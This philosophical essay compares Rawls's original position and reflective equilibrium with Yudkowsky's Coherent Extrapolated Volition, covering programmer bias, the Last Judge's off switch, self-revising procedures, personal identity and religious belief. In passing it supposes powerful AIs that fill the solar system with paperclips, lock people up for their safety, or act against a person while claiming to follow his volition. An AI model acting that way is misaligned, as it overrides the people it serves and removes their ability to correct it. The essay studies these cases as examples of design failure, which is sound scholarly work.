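A later revision looks more like rigging. The parties all belong to one generation, though they do not know which, and they cannot change what earlier generations saved. If they care only about their own prospects, they have no reason to save anything for their successors. Rawls thought this plainly unjust, so in *A Theory of Justice* he had the parties care about their immediate descendants. This change seems to have no support apart from the result it gives, and he later replaced it with a different solution.

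Dworkin describes some limits on these revisions. People are surer of some convictions than of others, and changing the surer ones takes a stronger argument. Most would give up a view about killing foreign civilians in war before they gave up the view that a state must not execute its own innocent citizens. A principle also has to appeal to people in its own right, not just fit their judgments. Suppose someone showed that people's everyday judgments all help to keep one class in power. The principle that this class should rule would fit those judgments, but nobody would take this as a reason to accept it, and the discovery would make the judgments themselves suspect.

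Dworkin argues that whether people can legitimately revise their convictions depends on what a theory of justice is. On his "natural model", convictions are observations of a moral reality. Someone who discards a conviction because it doesn't fit the theory is "cooking the evidence", like a naturalist who rubs out a footprint that doesn't fit his description of an animal. On his "constructive model", people are building a public set of principles to live by. They may give up a conviction that doesn't fit those principles, because it is unfair for officials to use power without a consistent theory that others can inspect. Dworkin argues that reflective equilibrium makes sense only on the constructive model.

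This distinction helps explain why Yudkowsky is much stricter than Rawls. He wanted the AI to answer a factual question about what people would want, and a programmer who adjusts the procedure until he likes the answer is then destroying evidence. But no fact settles which definition of "want" the AI should start from. Somebody has to construct that definition, and adjustment is much easier to defend at that stage.

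### Three tries

Gerrymandering means drawing electoral districts so that one's own party wins. Yudkowsky uses the word for programmers who search through acceptable procedures for one that suits them especially well. He would still allow them "at least three tries", which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future.

A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among *n* such options carries log₂ *n* bits, and log₂ 3 is about 1.58. He warns against going through sixteen procedures, which would be 4 bits. (If the programmers can also reject the third try and give up, they are choosing among four outcomes, which makes 2 bits.)

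The figure measures only the influence that programmers gain by looking at results and choosing among them. It leaves out the much larger influence they had when they chose which three procedures to write. It also doesn't measure how much depends on the choice, since a single bit could decide whether a future has slavery in it. Yudkowsky acknowledges the influence that the figure leaves out, writing that the programmers' choices will make huge differences whether they like it or not, and that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

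His reason for the rule comes from an odd thought experiment. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are clever and cautious enough to build such an AI and sincerely afraid of getting it wrong, asks what advice he would give them, and tries to follow it himself. He would certainly tell them not to check whether humanity ends up Muslim and adjust the procedure if it doesn't. Reflective equilibrium would allow that adjustment. The programmers hold some terrible convictions very firmly, and would revise the procedure until it agreed with them. Rawls's method has the same problem in principle, but the stakes are lower, because a fanatic who revises the original position to suit himself only produces a bad book.

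For the same reason, Yudkowsky refuses to write a bill of rights into the first version. He guesses that its successor will contain one, but he expects that if he wrote ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong, and the mistakes might last.

If people's extrapolated wishes do not cohere, he does allow the programmers to try another plausible definition of what humanity wants, provided they look only for coherence, try few alternatives and stop at the first that is good enough. In his example, they vary how far to extrapolate and try two orders of evaluation. A programmer can do this without any view on what people ought to want. Some of his other fallbacks are less neutral. If the programmers reject the outcome, he suggests extrapolating "an idealized generic human" with an initial push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilization of only exceptionally nice people. Someone has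 to decide who is nice, and he himself says it should not be the programmers.

In the later restatement, Yudkowsky gives a statistical reason for allowing few tries. If a project needed a dozen, he writes, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. This is a good objection to Rawls's method too, since a description he has revised until it passes every test he can think of may be fitted only to those tests. However, Rawls's critics have had half a century to think of other tests, and his theory was open to revision all that time.

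### The judge and the Greeks

Yudkowsky's Last Judge may answer only 1 (proceed) or 0 (stop), and cannot ask for the same future with more freedom of speech in it. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not", as Yudkowsky puts it. He thinks anyone may refuse to take part in a project, whereas someone who adjusts a running CEV is taking over the world. In the restatement, Yudkowsky imagines the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that nothing else about the outcome can reach the programmers. (He also adds a yes-or-no vote by the extrapolated contributors to the project.)

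The restatement gives an example of why looking at the result is dangerous. Suppose the ancient Greeks had invented superintelligence. If they had programmed in their own values, it would have pursued glorious death in battle forever. Suppose they write a CEV instead, then look at the result and are horrified to find a future with hardly any glorious deaths in it. If they correct this "error", they defeat the purpose of using a CEV. But if they refuse to look and the program has a bug, the AI may turn them all into paperclips.

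Rawls would treat the horror as a clash between a firm judgment and the output, and would ask which to revise. This method gives the wrong result for the Greeks, at least at first, because their love of glorious death is one of their firmest convictions. In a more recent example from the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky thinks that if Americans of 1800 could have seen the year 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He concludes that something about a good future is guaranteed to horrify people who see it in advance.

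The judge therefore has to distinguish horror at a malfunction from horror at moral progress. Yudkowsky gives a case that he finds hard himself, in which the AI lets each infant develop as its own extrapolated volition directs. A six-month-old doesn't want to become an adult human, so it might grow into something else. The judge would see weeping parents and read wise philosophical justifications for what had happened to their children. A reader of Rawls who met such a result could keep most of the theory and revise the part about infants, but the Last Judge can only accept the whole future, including the parents' grief, or reject all of it.

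### A procedure that rewrites itself

Although the programmers may not revise the procedure to suit their judgments, the procedure may revise itself. Several writers have compared this to Rawls. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, calls CEV's "process of iterated reflection" analogous to reflective equilibrium. If the two are similar enough, CEV has its own way to make the kind of correction that Yudkowsky forbids the programmers to make.

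The revision works in rounds. The AI uses an initial procedure, *D*₀, to extrapolate people and work out what procedure they would prefer, *D*₁. It then runs *D*₁ to find out what procedure the newly extrapolated people would prefer, and so on. It stops when it reaches a procedure *D** that the people extrapolated by *D** would choose again. In Yudkowsky's example, "wiser" is undefined at first, so the AI cannot ask what definition of wisdom a wiser Fred would choose, but it can ask what definition he would choose if he knew more and thought faster. It can then ask the Fred who is wiser by that definition for a better one, while tracking how far he has moved from the original Fred.

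This resembles the regress that Rawls avoided, in which each contract needs an earlier one to set its terms. Here, each step instead sets the terms of the next, and the process may reach a stable result. It still needs a first step, since, as Yudkowsky says, "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum".

It may also settle in more than one place. Suppose one version of *D*₀ extrapolates Fred through fifty years of solitary study, and another through fifty years of village life. The first Fred concludes that solitary study is the way to discover what one wants, and the second that only people who live closely together can discover it. Each Fred would choose the procedure that produced him, so neither procedure would ever replace itself. Yudkowsky expected that different starting points might lead to different "attractors" of this kind. He suggested that a CEV could survey them to see whether one stood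 out as best. He responded "okay. Whatever" to the possibility that several might be acceptable, each optimal by its own standard.

Reflective equilibrium has the same weakness, since people who start from different convictions may end with different theories. Brink (1987) points out in *Rawlsian Constructivism in Moral Theory* that if moral facts are whatever people would believe in reflective equilibrium, there is a single set of them only if there is a single equilibrium. If there are several, the view becomes a form of relativism. By the same reasoning, if CEV has several endpoints, "what humanity wants" partly depends on which procedure the programmers happened to write first. That may be tolerable if life would be pleasant under all of the endpoints, as Yudkowsky seems to have thought, but it weakens the claim that the AI is only reporting a fact about people.

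A more important problem with Sarma's analogy is where the judgments that test each procedure come from. In reflective equilibrium, people test the original position against judgments they already hold. Their belief that the landowner's bargain was unjust could show that something was wrong with the contract because the belief did not come from the contract. CEV is tested by judgments that it produces itself. If *D*₀ makes people a little too fond of order, that fondness will affect how they judge *D*₀, and they may well approve of it. Yudkowsky jokes about a procedure that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads his wishes from the waving leaves. He thinks Fred would object, but the procedure never consults the real Fred, and it might read the leaves as approval.

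Self-revision can still correct many mistakes. For example, an error in how the AI combines people's wishes need not affect their ability to notice it, just as voters can use a clumsy voting system to adopt a better one. But self-revision cannot reliably correct an error in extrapolating the judgment people use to make corrections. CEV's only safeguards against such errors are the programmers' care beforehand and the Last Judge's single yes-or-no decision.

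### Why idealize at all

So far the argument has assumed that Fred's wishes under better conditions deserve more weight than his current wishes, and that the difficulty is describing those conditions. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks what justifies assuming this. A man who wants to know the time has a reason to keep his watch working, because the correct time doesn't depend on what his watch shows. If it did, he wouldn't need to worry about a dying battery. So people who think that a person's attitudes make things valuable, rather than merely detect their value, need some other reason to prefer the attitudes the person would have in ideal conditions. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a later reply to a critic, Enoch complains that such philosophers rarely count all of people's actual responses and instead privilege some of them.

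One reply is that without idealization nobody could be morally mistaken. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, attacks the view that whatever a person disapproves of is thereby wrong for that person. If this were so, everyone would already be as morally discerning as possible, and reflection would be pointless. The argument shows that what is right must be able to differ from what a person now thinks is right. It leaves open which hypothetical attitudes should set the standard, since even the attitudes Fred would have after a random change to his brain could differ from his current ones.

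*Normative Reasons*, a more recent reply to Enoch, uses an analogy with colour. Even if being red consists in looking red to people, it can matter how and when they look. A white shirt under a red lamp looks red but isn't. Values might likewise depend on people's attitudes and still leave room for error. But the conditions for judging colour are ordinary, such as daylight and good eyesight, so the analogy gives more support to asking Fred again when he is sober and has slept than to asking him after fifty years of growth that no human being has gone through.

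Enoch's question is easy to answer for Fred and the diamond, because there is a fact about where the diamond is and Fred was trying to pick the box that contained it. The question becomes hard when extrapolation changes what Fred wants for its own sake, because then there are rival idealizations and the facts do not determine which to use. Suppose Fred will eventually read both a missionary and a sceptic, but whichever he reads first shapes how he takes the other. Both orders leave him with the same information but different values. The AI could follow his present views about how to form his values, but he may have none, or have foolish ones. It could use the order an improved Fred would prefer, but each improved Fred is likely to prefer the order that produced him.

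Rawls can answer a question like Enoch's about his own device. He privileges people behind the veil because their ignorance makes the choice fair, and fairness is a moral reason that he states openly. Yudkowsky's nearest equivalent is that extrapolation is what it means to help someone. This is convincing in the diamond example, but less so as the changes get larger.

### Designers who cannot see the result

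The accusation of rigging is weaker against Yudkowsky in one respect, because a designer can rig a procedure only by knowing roughly what it will produce. Rawls had his two principles in view while he worked on the original position, and his parties' reasoning takes a few pages that anyone can follow. Nobody can work out what several billion people would want after decades of imagined growth. In 2004 Yudkowsky charged members of his mailing list for speculating about it, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass until the singularity, mainly because he thought it a waste of time. In the restatement, he also argues for describing directions of change, such as learning new facts, because defining progress as a move towards liberal democracy assumes that the destination is already known.

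This defence addresses intentions better than effects. Nagel did not need to show that Rawls meant to favour individualists, and a procedure can favour reflective people over obedient ones without anybody planning it. Yudkowsky also had some hopes for the result, writing that there is "light in us somewhere" and that the question was whether CEV would find it.

Ignorance of the result also makes an honest mistake harder to correct. When critics found that the original position favoured some ways of life, Rawls had decades to defend that bias, revise the conditions or change his mind about the judgment. CEV's programmers could do much the same while the procedure was still only a definition on paper, provided that their reasons for each clause did not depend on the future they hoped to get. Once they can see the predicted result, they are allowed to stop it, and perhaps to try twice more.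 After the AI begins to act, they have no further say, and any correction has to come from the extrapolated versions of people that the procedure models.

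## From 1982: a thought experiment anyone can repeat and a computation no one can

### The villager and her faith

Nagel complained that primary goods do little for some people, such as a villager who wants to live among neighbours of her own faith. A deeper complaint is that nobody can leave out her faith when choosing on her behalf, because it is part of who she is. In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice*, first published in 1982, Sandel (1998) argued that Rawls can put justice ahead of every other value only if people have no aims or attachments that are part of who they are, and can always step back from any of their aims and decide whether to keep it. He called such a person an unencumbered self.

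The villager's faith is part of who she is. If someone asks what she would want without it, she may reasonably answer that the question is about somebody else. Sandel thought that loyalties to a family, a people or a country are often like this. He thought someone with no such loyalties would be a person without character, not an especially free one.

Sandel claims that if you take away a person's aims, there is no person left to do the choosing. This goes further than the objection that nobody can choose rationally without knowing their aims. That objection applies to a man with amnesia, who may choose badly until he remembers what he cares about but is still the same man.

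### Playing Monopoly

Rawls (1985), in *Justice as Fairness*, replied that the original position is "simply a device of representation", and that anyone who finds a theory of the self in it is under an illusion. He starts from a moral conviction he expects readers to share, that a person's social position is not a good reason for them to accept principles that favour people in that position, or to expect others to accept them. Rawls represents this conviction by stipulating that the parties don't know their social position. Their other gaps in knowledge work the same way. Each stands for a reason that ought not to count, and implies nothing about what a person is underneath. People can reason as the parties do without believing that they are such selves, just as they can play Monopoly without believing that they are landlords.

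Rawls gave a similar answer to another critic, Richard Brandt, who had objected in 1979 that the argument from the original position relies on bad psychology. Rawls replied that he had stipulated the parties' motives rather than predicted what human beings would do if they forgot who they were. He wanted the parties' choice to follow from the stipulations as a theorem follows from axioms, in "a kind of moral geometry", so observing how real people choose would not refute the derivation.

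Rawls also accepts most of what Sandel says about the villager's experience. He agrees that people may find it unthinkable to see themselves apart from their religion, and that without it they might see no point in carrying on. But he separates this "nonpublic identity" from a person's identity in law. When Saul of Tarsus became Paul the Apostle, his deepest aims changed, but under a just constitution he would have kept his property and basic rights. Some societies have made rights depend on religion. Rawls rejects such arrangements when he claims that citizens are independent of their aims, and this claim doesn't require a theory of the soul.

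*Reassessing the Self* (2025), a defence of Rawls, similarly argues that Sandel conflates Rawls's account of moral personhood with the hypothetical position. That seems right about the parties. The villager still has to think it fair to set her faith aside when she judges her society's institutions, and she may refuse. But then she and Rawls disagree about politics, and he can argue about that without first settling what a self is.

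### Which Fred?

Sandel's objection doesn't apply to extrapolation in its original form, because the villager keeps her faith. Extrapolation is even fairly close to Sandel's own view that people discover their aims by reflecting on who they already are, since the AI starts with who Fred is and works out where reflection would lead him.

Rawls's reply does not apply to extrapolated volition, however. An AI that says Fred would give up his hatred of Steve is making a prediction about a particular man. Brandt's complaint would be justified here, since bad psychology would make the prediction wrong. The AI must also hold that the man it predicts Fred would become is still Fred, or is close enough to Fred for his wishes to count as Fred's.

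Yudkowsky asked whether the hunter-gatherer Fred would recognize any of the "future Freds" who could write an AI. He used the plural because chance events would send Fred in different directions, and the different Freds would probably write different AIs. Each has an equal claim to be what Fred would become.

Rawls's example of Saul can be extended to extrapolated volition. Suppose an AI watches Saul set out for Damascus to arrest Christians, and predicts that a Saul who knew more would become Paul. It hides the Christians and reports that it has acted on Saul's volition. Hiding them was right for the Christians' sake, but Saul would be astonished to hear that he had wanted it. The law can decide who owns Saul's tent-making tools without deciding whether Paul may speak for Saul, but extrapolation has to decide whether he may.

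Rawls avoids the problem of what makes someone the same person over time because he expects philosophers to go on disagreeing about it. He notes that the problem gets harder if, as Derek Parfit holds, continuity of fundamental aims counts towards being the same person. A change of character is then no longer sharply distinct from a change of person.

CEV can't avoid the question of whether the extrapolated Fred is still Fred, and the usual tests of personal identity are not much help. The two don't share a body, since the extrapolated Fred exists only in the AI's calculations. The real Fred will live another fifty years without ever becoming him. The extrapolated Fred would remember Fred's childhood, but so would a Fred brainwashed by a cult.

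Yudkowsky comes nearest to an answer with his measure of distance, which also takes into account the extent to which the AI reached a wish by "firm steps". Perhaps the original Fred is connected to the extrapolated one by a series of changes, each acceptable to the Fred before it. But someone can accept each step without accepting the whole sequence. The villager might agree to read one book, then to meet its author, then to miss one service, even though she would have refused at the start if she had seen where this led. The length of a step also depends on custom. Yudkowsky suspected that if people routinely edited their own minds, they would regard the loss of Fred's hatred as a short-distance change, much like his learning where the diamond is.

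More knowledge can itself be a change of this kind. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes a common ideal, a "birds-eye" view from which a person knows what it would be like to live each of their possible lives. To take that view, the villager would have to know from the inside what it is like to live without her faith and not miss it. She might then be unable to believe as she did before. If so, nobody who holds the faith as she does could take that view, and it is hard to see why a judgment of her faith made from it should count as hers.

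Some wishes avoid these problems. Yudkowsky points out that Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he still would not want anyone to build an AI that fills the solar system with paperclips. The future Freds would surely agree, so it makes no difference which of them the AI consults. Sandel's objection is weak against a CEV that acts only on wishes like this one, but strong against one that would act on the villager's loss of faith.

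### What the AI would compute

Christian Rovner asked in 2004 whether the AI would treat the wishes of present and past humans as data and extend the trends. That would be a much easier calculation. If support for a reform had risen from 20% to 60% over fifty years, the AI could predict 100% after another fifty. But a trend doesn't show whether people were becoming better informed or following a fashion.

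Yudkowsky replied that the AI should model each mind individually, starting from a complete readout of Fred's brain or from something rougher. He thought that once a definition specifies what to predict about Fred, the AI needs only the ability to weigh evidence well, not moral insight, to approximate the answer. He considered it hopeless to write this as an ordinary program and thought the programmers would have to teach the task to an AI that was already generally intelligent.

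Yudkowsky did not expect a single correct answer, though the word "compute" suggests one. He thought quantum events alone might leave no definite answer, even in principle. The output is a range of possible wishes with probabilities attached. If Fred would keep his island's funeral rites in half of his possible futures and drop them in the other half, an AI that knew everything about Fred could report only that the two outcomes were equally likely.

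Humanity as a whole may be easier to predict than Fred. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that was 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on something. Simple statistics give this some support. If each of *n* people independently has an 80% chance of ending up in favour, the share in favour has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*), which is only 0.04 percentage points for a million people.

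But the imagined people grow up together, so they are not independent. One charismatic teacher in the extrapolation could sway a hundred million of them at once, and whether she appears may be a matter of chance. Growing up together makes the extrapolation more human, but it also weakens the averaging that would make it predictable.

The models must also not be too detailed, or a simulation of Fred might be a conscious being whom the AI created just to answer a question. Yudkowsky wanted to rule this out but worried that the restriction might bias the results, particularly about what counts as a conscious simulation. He asked readers to raise the issue with him again in a year.

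### Three ways to get Fred wrong

Suppose the AI incorrectly reports that an extrapolated Fred would almost certainly drop the funeral rites. There are at least three possible explanations for the error.

The definition may be wrong, so that the procedure, in Yudkowsky's words, "works as designed, but not as planned". For example, the programmers might have described better thinking as long, uninterrupted thinking, which produces a Fred who has not attended a funeral for decades and has lost interest in funerals. The AI has correctly worked out what that Fred wants, but nobody meant this by Fred's volition.

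Or the AI may have the wrong model of Fred. He jokes about the rites to amuse his friends, but he weeps at every funeral. An AI that learned about him mostly from his jokes would extrapolate from a false picture of him. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming*, an Alignment Forum post, asks what kind of model captures the part of a person that could grow wiser, and argues that CEV supplies no theory of that part. One of its thought experiments concerns a program that imitates someone on Twitter. The criticism seems fair, since a program could imitate everything Fred says without containing anything that would mature if it ran longer.

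Finally, the calculation may be wrong even if the AI has a good definition and a good model. Simulating fifty years of Fred's life takes a long time, so the AI simulates five and assumes that he continues in the same direction. It correctly predicts that the rites bore him in his twenties, but not that he would refuse to give them up after burying his parents.

Let *W* be what Fred's volition ought to mean, *D* the programmers' definition, *m* Fred's actual mind, *m′* the AI's model of it and *E* the AI's estimate. The answer is reliable only if all three of these hold at least approximately:

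- *W* = *D*(*m*), so the definition is right.
- *D*(*m*) = *D*(*m′*), so the model is right in every respect that matters to the definition.
- *D*(*m′*) = *E*, so the calculation is right.

Spread doesn't mean that the definition, the model or the calculation has failed, because *D*(*m*) may itself be a range. More computing power helps with the calculation and more evidence about Fred helps with the model, but neither helps with the definition. A smarter machine would only apply a bad definition more accurately.

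One could doubt whether *W* exists. A commenter on the blog post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* distinguishes theories that say what is good from CEV, which only tries to approximate it. If CEV is an approximation, its definition can be wrong. If instead a thing is good for Fred because his extrapolated self would want it, there seems to be no independent good for the definition to get wrong. Yudkowsky allows that the definition could be wrong, since he says that volition "as defined" should turn out to be what people intuitively want. He therefore tests the definition against intuitions, as Rawls does, even though he wants the answer to be a matter of fact.

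The original position can be defined wrongly, or its result can be calculated wrongly. Nagel objected to the definition, and Rawls accepts that someone might object that he has modelled persons or their deliberations unsuitably. The critics who thought that only cautious people would choose the two principles objected to the calculation, saying that Rawls had misjudged what follows from his own description. The reasoning is also less deductive than he hoped. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position*, he later granted that the parties could appeal to indefinitely many considerations, so weighing them takes judgment as well as deduction.

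The original position cannot contain a wrong model of Fred, because it contains no model of him. Psychology matters later, when Rawls asks whether a society based on his principles would be stable. It might not be if people are more envious than he thinks, but that is a question about people in general, which anyone can study.

The errors that extrapolation adds are therefore errors in the model, and they are very hard to catch. The AI can test its model by predicting what Fred will say tomorrow and then listening to him. Yudkowsky relied on something like this when he wrote that if the AI could not predict people's moral judgments, the attempt would fail early, visibly and harmlessly. But two models might both predict everything Fred says this year and give completely different predictions about Fred after fifty years of growth, and no one can check those predictions because that Fred does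 not exist.

### Who can check the answer

Anyone can check Rawls's argument by working through it. A reader who thinks the parties would gamble on a riskier principle can say why, and other readers can answer. Researchers have since put language models behind the veil, but the exercise doesn't require them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three points of view in Rawls's theory: those of the parties, of the citizens of an ideally just society, and of "you and me", who make the final judgment. It adds that even if someone found a very complicated proof of the two principles that used no contract, Rawls would still want the original position to help citizens understand the proof.

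The exercise can also affect the person who does it. Lefebvre (2021), in *The Spiritual Exercises of John Rawls*, interprets the original position as a voluntary practice, like the meditations of ancient philosophers, that people can take up at any time to become more just. The comparison may be a little grand, but someone who often asks what they would think of a law if they didn't know their own income may become fairer. Extrapolating Fred's volition improves a model of him but doesn't change Fred himself.

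Rawls's idea of justification depends on this openness. In his view, justifying a principle means addressing people who disagree and starting from something they already accept. The principles then give all citizens, rich or poor, a shared basis for examining their institutions in front of one another. This requires both the principles and the reasons for them to be public.

Yudkowsky hoped for something like public principles. He wanted the background rules of a future world to be understandable, and few enough for people to learn in a reasonable time. But he listed this as a feature of a later system, so the first version does not guarantee it.

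Yudkowsky opposed publishing the reasons because he guessed that people would then stop thinking for themselves. The AI is trying to predict how Fred would work things out. If Fred learns to settle every question by asking the AI, it will eventually predict only that he would ask the AI. *On the limits of idealized values*, a later essay on the view that people should value what an ideal version of themselves would value, describes a related problem it calls "passivity", in which someone waits to find out what they would become and so puts off a decision that is theirs to make.

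Yudkowsky also mentions in passing that he would like to know his own choices had influenced the result, but not in enough detail to tempt him to manipulate his extrapolated vote. Privacy is another problem, because the AI would have to tell the whole island that Fred hates Steve to explain why it left a murder out of Fred's volition.

These are good reasons against a CEV that comments on everything it does, but much weaker reasons against letting anybody inspect it. A teacher may withhold answers so that her pupils do the work themselves, but another teacher should be able to see those answers.

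Asked what should happen if someone disagrees with a CEV, Yudkowsky lists reasons he might disagree himself: he may have missed some considerations, his own extrapolated volition may differ from humanity's, he may just be ornery, or the extrapolation may be wrong. An outside observer couldn't tell these apart without seeing the reasoning. He also calls it silly and dangerous to argue with one's own extrapolated volition, because one would be inventing objections to a good answer, but this assumes that the answer is good.

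Yudkowsky did want checks before the AI acted. His general rule was that programmers should trust no part of the system until they see that it works better than they do, and they might also appoint the Last Judge. A few people would carry out these checks once, and the public could not repeat them.

### Objections that gain from the silence

Dworkin's objection is stronger against CEV, because Rawls's answer to it relies on readers being able to follow the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the parties' agreement to a rule of inference, which adds no premise but takes the reader from the premises to the conclusion. If Fred accepts every clause in the definition of CEV, he has the premises, but the AI gives him the conclusion without the steps. Most people accept theorems on trust, which can be reasonable, but they do so because mathematicians show their proofs to one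 another.

Suspicions of bias are also harder to settle with extrapolated volition. Nagel could find a bias towards individualism by reading what Rawls had written about the parties, and a critic could examine the programmers' definition in the same way if they published it. But the definition would not reveal a bias that came from the models, for instance because quiet people leave less evidence of what they think.

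Sandel's problem gets worse if nobody explains a short-distance wish to Fred. He gets no chance to recognize it as his own, and a wish he would have accepted in five minutes looks the same to him as one he could never understand.

How much this matters depends on what the AI does. If it cured malaria, people could judge the result by counting the sick, and few would ask to see the calculation. Suppose instead that the AI stopped the villager's community from passing its faith on to its children, because it predicted that the villagers would want this after fifty years of growth. The villagers could not tell from anything they observed whether the AI had understood them or made a mistake.

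## From 1985: rules for institutions and the whole of a person's values

When Rawls told his critics that the original position was only a device of representation, he also narrowed its use. In *A Theory of Justice* he had suggested that a contract might yield more or less an entire ethical system. By 1985 he claimed only that his principles suited the political, social and economic institutions of a modern constitutional democracy. He left open whether they would suit other societies or could be extended into a general account of right and wrong.

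Many moral theories are general. A utilitarian, for example, applies one principle to a lie between friends, a country's constitution and a treaty between states. Rawls argues that no such theory can be the public basis of a modern democracy, because free citizens will not all accept it. He traces this disagreement to the wars of religion that followed the Reformation, and to the principle of toleration, constitutional government and large market economies that developed afterwards. People who live under these institutions hold conflicting views of what makes life worth living, which politics cannot reconcile. A state that founded its constitution on one of those views would have to force it on everyone else.

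Rawls concluded that he had to "apply the principle of toleration to philosophy itself". He takes no position on whether moral truths exist independently of what people think, and he offers his theory as something citizens could willingly agree on, not as true. He starts from ideas he finds already present in democratic life, such as the idea that society is a fair system of cooperation between free and equal people. He hopes that believers and unbelievers will then support the same principles for different reasons, which he calls an overlapping consensus. A Baptist might support freedom of worship because she thinks forced prayers are worthless to God, and an atheist might support it because he doesn't want to pray.

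This still leaves room for disagreement. Rawls describes a long quarrel among democrats between the tradition of Locke, which gives more weight to freedom of conscience and property, and that of Rousseau, which gives more weight to equal political liberties and public life. He offers his two principles to settle it. But citizens can have that argument without first agreeing on how to live. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, Rawls treats equality as a background matter, one for the constitution and the laws that structure institutions.

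### Why the AI needs everything

Extrapolation covers everything that makes a person choose as they do. Yudkowsky mentions love, fun, fairness, self-reliance and naughtiness as well as moral argument. If someone insists that one value matters most, their brain produced that statement, so the AI will find the value when it models the person. He also hoped extrapolation would reveal crimes that nobody has noticed yet. His candidates include sending children to school, keeping chimpanzees in cages and buying mass-manufactured tools.

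He explains why a shorter list would fail with a simplified model, in which what a person cares about is a sum of separate drives:

*U*(*x*) = *U*₁(*x*) + *U*₂(*x*) + … + *U*₂₄₅(*x*)

Here *x* is a possible state of the world, and each term measures how well *x* satisfies one drive. Suppose programmers write ten commandments that capture the first ten terms fairly well. The AI then pursues those ten and disregards the other 235. It might keep everyone safe by locking them up, because liberty was the eleventh. (Yudkowsky didn't think that human psychology really runs on such a function, and the number 245 is only illustrative.)

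In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) make the same point with a genie that will enforce any consistent set of moral principles exactly as stated, throughout the universe and forever. A genie told to minimize human suffering painlessly kills everybody, and one told to satisfy human desires may rewire people's brains so that they want only to lie quietly on the ground. They conclude that the most promising goals for a very powerful AI are those that refer to what people would want under better conditions.

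Rawls can leave most of human life out of his theory because the people who live under his principles will look after it. If a constitution doesn't mention music, for example, citizens can decide for themselves what to do about it. But if CEV's programmers forgot to include music in the AI's goal, the AI might destroy every piano for its metal, and people could not stop an AI that powerful. CEV needs its wide scope because Yudkowsky expected the AI to have this much power, and an AI that carried out one limited task would not need it. As a result, CEV has to deal with the questions that Rawls had decided to keep out of politics.

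### A devout citizen

Religion is the clearest case. Suppose the villager who wants to live among neighbours of her own faith believes that God commands a weekly day of rest. She keeps it strictly and wants to raise her children to do the same.

Behind the veil, the party who represents the villager doesn't know that she is devout, because Rawls hides people's conceptions of the good along with their class and talents. The party does know that she might have a faith and that it might be unpopular. Nobody who took religious duties seriously would gamble on belonging to the majority, so the parties choose equal liberty of conscience, which lets the villager and her neighbour keep different days of rest.

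No one asks whether God commands the day of rest, and she has the same freedom if he doesn't. Rawls describes citizens as "self-originating sources of valid claims", meaning that her claims carry weight because she makes them. She doesn't have to show that her worship is useful to society or that her theology is correct. Under the same principles, she can't make the whole country rest on her holy day, even if God does command it. If she is right about God, that is a serious loss that the theory can't take into account.

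Extrapolation starts with her as a devout person and works out what she would want if she knew more. Her faith includes claims about the world, which the AI will confirm or correct, as it corrects Fred's belief about the diamond. Yudkowsky's own examples all go against religious belief. Fred, for instance, learns that his celestial beings are a myth. Yudkowsky would also advise the al-Qaeda programmers of his thought experiment to put safeguards around any look at the outcome, because he doesn't want them to discover "that we'll all end up as atheists" and be tempted to meddle.

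He doesn't build atheism into the design. If some scripture really is the source of all goodness (his example is the Pnakotic Manuscripts, which H. P. Lovecraft made up), he tells its followers "you're covered", because people who knew more would recognize it. A believer who is sure of her faith could accept this as a fair test. It treats doctrines equally in that it holds them all to the same standard, which some will fail, whereas Rawls's principles don't test her beliefs at all. In practice, "knew more" means that the AI adds its own beliefs to its model of each person, so if it is wrong about God, it puts the same mistake into every believer it models.

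A further difficulty is what the correction would leave behind. In a 2013 comment, Yudkowsky describes someone about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. An AI could model how this person makes decisions, separate what they want for its own sake from what they believe, replace their beliefs with its own, and run the model again. The model would then predict that the person chooses water. This works because the person's thirst is easy to distinguish from their mistake about the glass.

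The villager's faith is harder to divide. Perhaps she keeps the day of rest only because she thinks God commands it, and would stop once the AI removed that belief. Perhaps she has come to love it for its own sake and would keep it without believing in God. Or she may want to obey God for its own sake, in which case removing the belief leaves her with an aim that nothing could satisfy. She may not know which of these is true, since she has never had a reason to find out.

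Even if every extrapolated villager lost her faith, the AI would not necessarily act against the real villager. Many people who leave a religion stay fond of it, or at least think others should be free to practise it. Some leave angry and would like to see its schools closed. Under Rawls's principles, the villager's freedom does not depend on which kind of unbeliever she would become.

### Rawls's own extrapolation

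Rawls does have something close to extrapolation in a different part of his theory. In Chapter VII of *A Theory of Justice*, he asks what is good for a particular person, and answers that it is the plan of life they would choose with "deliberative rationality", after reflecting carefully, in light of all the relevant facts, on what it would be like to carry out each plan. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) traces this idea back at least to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered the view that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of all his possible actions.

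This chooser resembles the extrapolated Fred much more than the parties do, because he keeps his own aims, gains information and thinks carefully. Rawls also accepts whatever answer this produces. Rawls imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass on well-kept lawns, and concludes that, if this really is the man's nature, a good life for him centres on counting grass.

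Rawls uses deliberative rationality for a limited purpose, though, which is to support his claim that primary goods are useful for almost any plan of life. He notes that judgments about a person's good may rely on full knowledge of the facts, whereas the veil restricts what people may use in choosing principles of justice. Citizens have to agree on what is just, but they don't need to agree on whether the villager should give up her day of rest, and her friends may advise her as they please.

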